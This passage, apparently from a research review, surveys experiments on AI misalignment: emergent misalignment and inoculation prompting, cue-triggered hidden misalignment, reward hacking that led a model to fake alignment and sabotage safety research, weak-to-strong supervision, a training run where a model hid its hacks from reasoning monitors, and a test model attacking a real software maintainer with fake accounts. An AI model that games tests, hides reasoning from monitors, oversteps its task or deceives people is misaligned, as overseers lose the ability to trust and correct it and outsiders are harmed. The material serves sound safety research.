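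The percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different model grades the same answers or when the threshold for a bad answer changes. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover several times. The 20 percent figure therefore describes one model, one set of questions and one way of grading, not a general rate.

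### The same answers after a different request

The results from the teaching dataset suggested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues proposed. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

Tan and colleagues' simplest test used maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Training on them normally taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added before every example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. The training answers were identical in all these runs, so the added sentence determined which habit spread.

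Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the examples a higher probability. Suppose a model would reply to a maths question in Spanish with probability 0.01. The usual measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability, is then −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.99, the error falls to about 0.01, and training has almost nothing left to correct about the language. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still learns to use them.

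Wichers, Azarbal and others tested this idea at about the same time in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it more afterwards.

Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples. The trained model still wrote insecure code when they removed the instruction, but it almost never gave misaligned answers to the general questions. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code but no flaws did not help. The researchers had in effect chosen the narrow description over the broad one without changing any of the training answers. This is encouraging for optimists, because it means developers need not leave the outcome to chance when their data is ambiguous. But the method depends on developers knowing which bad trait their data might suggest.

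### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models were less safe than they looked. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers to a substantial share of the general questions. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so.

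They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler without any instruction. When given the same instruction again, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31 percent for models that had not been inoculated. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases. A person would expect that instruction to have the reverse effect, so this generalization was neither intended nor recognizable.

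Mixing in good data can hide a problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one about what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In an example from Evans, a user asks how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and the model suggests stealing cargo from ships.

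The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in standard tests, but 25 percent of the time when they told it to write its answers as a Python string.

These results qualify the argument that arbitrary exceptions are hard for a model to learn. The model learned something close to "be helpful unless the sea comes up", a rule that looks as artificial as "grue", because the poisonous recipes all involved fish and the harmless ones did not. It then applied the exception well beyond recipes. The standard tests gave a good estimate of p in the sum for practical weight when conversations resembled the tests, but a badly misleading one when conversations mentioned the sea. A tester who had not seen the training data would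 have had little reason to ask about the sea.

### Cheating in production training

All these datasets were artificial. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied a setup closer to how companies train their models. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before any of its tests run. MacDiarmid's team gave a model information about such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to them.

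At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than it was. Evans told Qureshi that when a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted reward, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers let it work on the code of a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the research.

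The model's conduct fits better with a character who cheats and has the other faults people associate with cheats than with the goal of making the tests pass. Someone who knew only that the model had learned to cheat would infer that goal, but it doesn't explain why the model would sabotage safety research. A list of goals that fit the reward would have been a poor guide to what the model would do, because the behaviour that mattered most came from traits associated with cheating.

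MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried two remedies, and Dubiński and colleagues report the results. Further training on conversations, guided by human preferences, reduced misalignment to zero on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own. Inoculation, in which the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, worked better. The model still cheated, but broad misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation to train Claude.

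*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists an instruction that tells the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this will help the developers understand their training environments. Another instruction in the paper says that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would use such tricks. A model that cheats under the first instruction is doing what it was asked to do, while a model that cheats under the second is doing what the instruction says only a dangerous system would do.

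Outside Anthropic, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With inoculation, models that cheated had about the same misalignment scores as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so its effect may depend on the model or the setting.

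Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model defended this view even under pressure. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, although there had been good reason to expect that it would cheat without becoming misaligned more generally. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had changed what the model said about cheating but had not removed the link between cheating and bad character, so the model's stated opinion of the behaviour was a poor guide to how learning it would change the model.

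### Training for good character

In June 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to test whether good behaviour can spread from narrow training as bad behaviour can. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and had a language model invent difficult situations, across 12 fields, that called for these traits. In one situation, a manager wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights will look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids the update or limits it to a few idle machines, and explains the remaining risk.

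These conversations replaced 5 percent of the usual training data, and the model was rewarded for answers that showed the trait. A comparison model was trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran both models on 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI already used for different purposes. The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of them, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

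In a second experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the new conversations was about programming. Learning only to get high scores wherever possible would not explain this drop in cheating, because cheating was the only way to pass. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training can generalize in ways that are both recognizable and intended.

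The gains depended more on the reward than on the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, scores improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, but on none when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The model trained on the traits also refused more often, in 23.9 percent of cases on the alignment tests compared with 13.2 percent, and in 2.7 percent of everyday conversations compared with 1.5 percent. Refusals do not explain the gains, because this model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models answered.

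The result shows that a trait can carry over from medicine to programming, but not that good character covers every case. The trait descriptions covered honesty, oversight and the avoidance of manipulation, and many of the evaluations tested the same things in another setting. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis. On 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall average. The blackmail and sabotage tests used invented scenarios in which a bad choice would harm nobody, so they are conflict tests about high-stakes conduct, not high-stakes cases themselves.

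The gains also fell far short of reliability. In a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 91.3 to 67.8 percent. Evans points out that almost any departure from good behaviour counts as misalignment, whereas developers want one quite specific kind of good behaviour nearly all the time. If a billion people use a model each month and one in a thousand encounters seriously misaligned behaviour, a million people encounter it.

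### One character or many habits?

If alignment were a single underlying quality, a model that did well on one alignment test should usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is higher than they would expect from chance but means that a model's rank on one test accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in its rank on another. The average fell to 0.063 when they adjusted for the models' general ability. Even the results of two tests for reward hacking were not closely correlated.

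This low correlation is compatible with the broad gains from training on good traits, because training can raise many scores at once even if those scores didn't move together before. A school might improve its pupils' marks in every subject by giving them breakfast, even if pupils who are good at history are no more likely than others to be good at maths. The scores did have some common structure, since a single factor accounted for 28.2 percent of the differences between models, which is more than chance would produce. Still, the low correlation matters for open cases, because developers who find that a model is honest in ten tests learn rather little, from that alone, about an eleventh test they cannot run.

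### What researchers could foresee

Many of these results surprised the researchers who obtained them. Ye and colleagues directly measured how hard such effects are to predict. They built an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist shutdown. The search produced 6,575 such datasets covering eight kinds of behaviour, and many also worked on models other than the small one used in the search.

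Machine-learning researchers then read 64 of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They would probably do better with ordinary training data, because much of the search favoured datasets with side effects that are hard to see. But ordinary data can have hidden effects too. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to make the model less honest.

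A leading language model predicted the behaviour correctly 86 percent of the time on the same 64 datasets, so much of what surprised people was predictable from the data in principle. Developers could use such a model to screen their data before training, although Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better at the task. Screening works best when somebody has already named the behaviour to look for. The researchers and the model both had candidate behaviours to choose from, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar situation has to think of the candidates first.

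## Experiments on questions that evaluators cannot check

Friedl and colleagues proved that a model trained on perfectly correct labels may still learn to predict its evaluator's judgement instead of the truth, but only experiments can show how often this happens. The most direct tests use questions that people can't check for themselves, because the two goals call for different answers only on those questions.

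Researchers cannot score a model on questions whose answers nobody can check, so they choose questions whose answers they know and hide those answers from a weaker or more restricted evaluator. They train a strong model on that evaluator's judgements, then score the model against the hidden answers. The evaluator represents people, and the strong model a future system that knows more than people do.

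If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, the data favour the evaluator's judgement over the truth, as in Theorem 5.1. A model that copies those mistakes is only doing what it was trained to do, and it would be impressive for a model to give true answers despite that training. If the evaluator is always right in training, as in Theorem 5.2, the data favour neither the evaluator's judgement nor the truth.

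### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind at OpenAI. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. A second copy of the large model learned from correct answers, which showed how well the student could have done. Their measure was

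performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. A student that does no better than its supervisor recovers nothing, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 100 percent.

In an image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a network from 2012, which was right 56.6 percent of the time. The student reached 64.2 percent, and the ceiling was 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, or 41.5 percent of the gap.

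The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on ethics, common sense and other subjects | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
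| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size, each supervising the next |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the ratings, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The last task matters most for this dispute, because the reward in reinforcement learning often comes from a model that predicts people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

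The confidence method changes the answer that the student learns from. Its target becomes

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict,

with α as high as 0.75. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being true and the student judges it true, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The student can then overrule its supervisor. This helps when the student's own verdicts are better than the labels, but a student inclined to flatter would become more confident in its flattery. In later tests of several proposed improvements by the research group EleutherAI, only a version of this method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

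### Mistakes that a student can copy

With unlimited data, a student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues' students did better partly because their training was short. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the true answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

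The kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the student every feature that the supervisor used, so that it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and the student barely improved on its supervisor. When they instead put the same number of mistakes into the labels at random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its labels.

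In a further test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and even with the confidence method it fell from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent. The students had the same knowledge as before but didn't use most of it once they could repeat an opinion. This is strong evidence that a bias towards the truth gives little protection when the evaluator's mistakes are easy to predict.

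Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out the mathematics for a simple kind of student, one whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. They divided the supervisor's error into a part E that the student is able to represent and a part F that it is not. In the simplest case, the squared errors are

supervisor: E² + F²
student: E² + A,

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student copies E and filters out F, so it beats its supervisor only if F² is larger than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's is 3 in the first and 6 in the second.

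Li and Cai also proved that unlabelled examples, however many there are, cannot always reveal which situation the developers are in. Correct labels can settle it, and a modest number may be enough. But the labels have to be relevant to the questions at issue, and developers have no such labels for questions that nobody can check.

### Describing the evaluator

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is a familiar mistake that models can learn, because raters who like agreement will reward it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) created a small version in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was.

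After ordinary training on these rewards, the model accepted wrong answers 47.9 percent of the time. Harris and colleagues then trained other copies with a note in each prompt saying how suggestible the evaluator was. When the note at test time described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a kind absent from their training, these copies accepted wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time. Attaching the notes at random gave no benefit.

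A model may well be predicting its evaluator, and the method directs it to predict a better one. Like inoculation prompting, it changes what the training examples imply without changing the answers being rewarded. But it worked in only six of nine training runs, and the developers had to know the evaluator's weakness to describe it. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, the notes raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 percent. The same model had scored 82.0 percent before training on the slanted articles, so the notes recovered less than half of the loss.

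### Nearly closing the gap

Later attempts to train models on weak labels have had mixed results. In one experiment in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. The largest reported success came in April 2026, on the preference task where Burns and colleagues' student models had done worst.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents at Anthropic, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, search for better ways to train a student model with four billion parameters using a supervisor model with half a billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days.

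One of their methods recovered 93 percent without using any true labels. It searched inside the student for a pattern that behaved consistently when two answers swapped places, and gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor's label. It then adjusted the student to be confident and to prefer the same answer whichever came first. The extra information came from the student's own knowledge and from a rule of logic that any correct judge must satisfy, although a consistent flatterer would satisfy it too.

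The agents had indirect access to the true labels, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and the scores were based on those labels. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. On a separate coding task, some ignored the supervisor and ran the programs to find out which worked. Developers would have no such scores for questions that nobody can answer.

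Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other tasks. The best one carried over to mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. They also tried one of the agents' leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training systems, but it gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's judgements well enough. So far, the 97 percent figure shows how much a small model's hidden knowledge can contribute when true scores guide the search, but not that developers could get the same result without those scores.

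### Correct labels on easier questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied labels that were right throughout training. They trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using school and university science, general knowledge and word problems in mathematics. They compared each model with one trained on hard questions and with one that had received no examples at all:

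gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

All three scores are for hard questions. Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70 and 100 percent of this gap. With Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, as few as ten easy examples in the prompt were enough. Easy data could even work better than hard data when the labels on hard questions were less reliable. In one test, it did so once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong.

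These percentages are not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who used the weak supervisor as their baseline. The benefit also shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On university science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57 percent. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, however, student models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

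Hase and colleagues' result rules out one way of generalizing badly. A model that saw third-grade questions might have inferred that it should answer like a nine-year-old, and it would then have done poorly on university physics. But the experiment does not distinguish giving the true answer from giving the answer a competent adult would put in the key. Both lead to the same choices on the university questions, because experts had written correct keys for those too. Optimists can cite the result as good evidence that knowledge carries over from easy questions to hard ones, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do where the answer key is wrong.

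### Sensors that can be fooled

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an event has happened. In a trusted set of simple cases, the measurements always match the truth. In an untrusted set of more complicated cases, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the event has not happened. A detector has to tell these fake successes from real ones without seeing any true labels for the untrusted set.

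In the simplest dataset, short computer programs describe a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and an object named "Diamond". A program might remove the diamond, leave a hard rock in its place and alter the other two checks so that they still pass. "The diamond is there" and "all the checks pass" fit the trusted set equally well, but they give different answers for this program.

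Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines. The results were worse for a set of stories in which an AI system either earns a required profit or deceives the auditors, for example with a forged bank website. Some detectors trained on the trusted stories, which were simple and correctly labelled, scored well below 50 percent, meaning they usually ranked the fake successes higher. A detector trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the model contained the information that these detectors had failed to use.

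The best method for the stories relied on disagreement among the measurements, which often means that somebody tried to fake them and only partly succeeded. Roger and colleagues trained a detector to recognize such cases, then applied it where every measurement was positive. It still fell well short of the detector trained on true answers. It also needs failed attempts to learn from, and a skilled deceiver may leave few of them.

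The task in the fourth dataset was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, which is close to the problem developers already face. No method did much better than the simple baselines. The models had between 350 million and seven billion parameters, and the ones used for this dataset were poor even at predicting the test results, so the failure may partly reflect a lack of ability. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports a related test, in which detectors were trained on easy, correctly labelled examples and then had to flag abnormal behaviour in harder ones. The detectors sometimes did very well, particularly in arithmetic, but the results varied greatly between models and tasks.

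### How far the stand-ins carry

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the answers. Much of that knowledge was probably in the models' pretraining text, since people post solutions to science questions online. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorized some of the answers to hard questions. A superhuman system's most important knowledge may not appear in anything people have written, and it could be harder to draw out.

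The experiment with pictures is some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. The student was built on a network trained on unlabeled images, so it could not have learned the categories from human captions. It still recovered 41.5 percent of the gap. However, the categories were everyday ones, such as animals and household objects, and a network may separate those more easily than safe plans from dangerous ones.

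A bigger problem with using small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors is that they make different mistakes. A small model makes odd mistakes that a large model's training gave it little reason to learn about. Pretraining text is full of human mistakes and discussions of why people make them, so a model trained on human judgements starts with a detailed picture of what people get wrong. The students in these experiments had no comparable picture of their supervisors' mistakes, so in this respect the experiments probably make the problem look easier than it is.

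Burns and colleagues found an encouraging trend: larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. If that continued, superhuman models would be the least likely to imitate their evaluators. But the larger students may have copied less because a small model's mistakes were hard for them to reproduce, and the test with the added sentence shows what can happen when mistakes are easy to reproduce. A superhuman model may predict a tired engineer's verdict almost as easily as the students read the supervisor's opinion in that test. Nobody can extend the trend to such a model without knowing what caused it.

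In other respects, the stand-ins may make supervision look harder than it will be. The gap between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4 is very large, but developers might supervise a system only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help supervise the next. Using intermediate models clearly helped in chess, though it helped little with the language questions and not at all with the chat preferences. People can also check evidence, run programs and ask other models for criticism, while a small supervisor only gives labels.

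An average score also doesn't show where the mistakes fall, which matters for practical weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, a student 84 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, so the student has recovered 80 percent of the gap. The student's remaining mistakes could be scattered at random, in which case p, the chance of an unintended choice in a given open case, would be small everywhere. But with the same score, they could include every case in which somebody has deliberately misled the supervisor, and p would be close to one in those cases.

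Burns and colleagues suggested a closer stand-in, having third graders supervise the strongest available models. The labels would then contain human mistakes that the models could predict from their training text, but adults would still know the correct answers.

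## What models have done in real training and use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose data or supervisors that would expose a problem. Commercial assistants provide a different kind of evidence, because companies train them for general use and huge numbers of people then ask them for things no developer had in mind. Optimists count the results among their best evidence.

### Ordinary use

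Suppose a child asks an assistant how to get to the farm where the family's old dog went to live. A current model can recognize this as a story told when a pet has died and suggest that the child ask their parents, instead of taking the request literally and looking for farms. Probably nobody trained it on this question, but it gives the answer its developers would want. Before language models, developers had to write an objective as a formula, and their agents exploited whatever the formula left out. One game-playing agent kept luring its opponent off a cliff because this earned enough points for an extra life.

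Assistants often handle small open cases like the child's question, and mostly do it well, which is evidence that p, the chance of an unintended choice, is low for everyday requests. It is higher for some other requests. Users complain that when a task is too hard, a coding assistant will sometimes leave part of it undone and report success. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35 percent of impossible programming tasks, even though the prompt asked it to say if a task was impossible.

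Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that models learn a lot about human values from human text. He also expects developers to have many chances to fail and learn, because he thinks no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize control. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

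Garriga-Alonso's point about human text is that inductive bias would make p small from the start. His point about repeated failure allows p to be large at first, as long as people notice and survive the failures. The history of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026, fits the second point better. Nearly all its severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" but did not think reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared completely. A released model's conduct therefore partly reflects developers' earlier corrections, and developers can correct only what they notice. In one training episode, the model reasoned about hiding its actions from the grader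 but left this out of its written notes.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* also gives some support to the first point. It traces most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties to pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. It does not separate the effect of pretraining on human text from the effect of the fine-tuning examples.

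Companies can estimate how often a fault occurs by sampling conversations. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives rates for metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how someone will score or test it instead of about the task. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a recent internal sample from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates are low, but they leave out any cases that nobody flagged for review.

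Automatic checks also raise false alarms, as Google DeepMind warns about its own check of 50,000 random user prompts. If one reply in 10,000 has a fault and a checker wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, a sample of 50,000 replies will contain about five faults and produce about 500 false alarms. If nobody read the flagged replies, the company would overestimate the fault rate about a hundredfold.

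Many worried researchers accept that today's models behave fairly well but doubt that this will last. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, values the chance to improve safeguards step by step, but told Transformer that the field is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than expected, but he expects much to break down once models are far more capable than people. One reason, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is that a system more powerful than humans can do many things that a weaker one cannot, including hiding its actions.

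A better-behaved model can also pose a greater risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and probably the one that posed its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, whose skill takes climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model makes the unintended choice half as often, but people trust it with work where each mistake does ten times the harm, the expected harm rises fivefold, and non-identifiability deserves more practical weight. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to also supervise such a model less closely.

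### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on the run, which was small and which Google did not use in any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

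If the 26 percent increase applies to the hacks themselves, every 1,000 hacks at the start of training became 1,260 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to about 459 and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, so the model's wording would have changed far more than its behavior.

In a comparable run, Google hid the model's reasoning from the scorer, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty, rather than continued training alone, caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

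A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning shortcuts either by not taking them or by taking them silently. The penalty alone does not favour either, but the rest of the reward can. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pass earns one point and mentioning a shortcut loses half a point. On a hard problem, an honest attempt passes 70 percent of the time and a shortcut always passes. Honest work then earns 0.7 points on average, an open shortcut 0.5 and a silent shortcut 1, so training would favour the silent shortcut. On problems that the model can always solve honestly, honest work and a silent shortcut both earn 1, so the reward favours neither.

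The hard problems resemble the learnable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, because the scorer reliably approves something it should reject. Developers could easily have mistaken the result for progress, since the model appeared to confess to fewer shortcuts. The run shows that this can happen by accident, but one small run isn't enough to estimate how often it happens in production.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Mowshowitz thinks reasoning is becoming harder to monitor anyway, possibly in part because rewards for other things put indirect pressure on it.

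### An attack on people outside the test

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, a reassuring result about high-stakes conduct, although two Claude models often refused to take part.

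Three months later, models in another AISI test acted against real people. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters, and had not told them to stay off the internet. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

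In a test with no connection to the outside world, a model would act in much the same way whether its goal was "get the data" or "get the data without harming outsiders". With internet access, its actions can differ depending on which goal it has. But what Mythos 5 did doesn't settle which goal it had, because a false belief could also explain it. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" and may have thought they were part of the exercise.

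To separate these explanations, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The investigators added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, so its actions could not reach the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and go beyond the task.

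Mythos 5 needed about four added facts, on average, before it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every observed run with 16 facts. If it had attacked only because it was honestly mistaken about the maintainer, the attacks should have become rarer as its answers improved. The model had the relevant concepts and applied them when asked, but it did not act on them during the task.

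When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit instruction changed its conduct far more than the facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. This counts in favour of instruction-following, though 3 in 25 is a poor result for so plain an instruction. It also offers limited reassurance about open cases, because developers can forbid an action by name only if they have thought of it.

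Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of motivated reasoning. It often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI system, although human programmers also use such assistants. Carelessness would produce some mistakes in each direction, but all the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The investigators think that training that rewards finishing tasks may be responsible, but they lacked the information about training needed to check.

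Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all Claude models.

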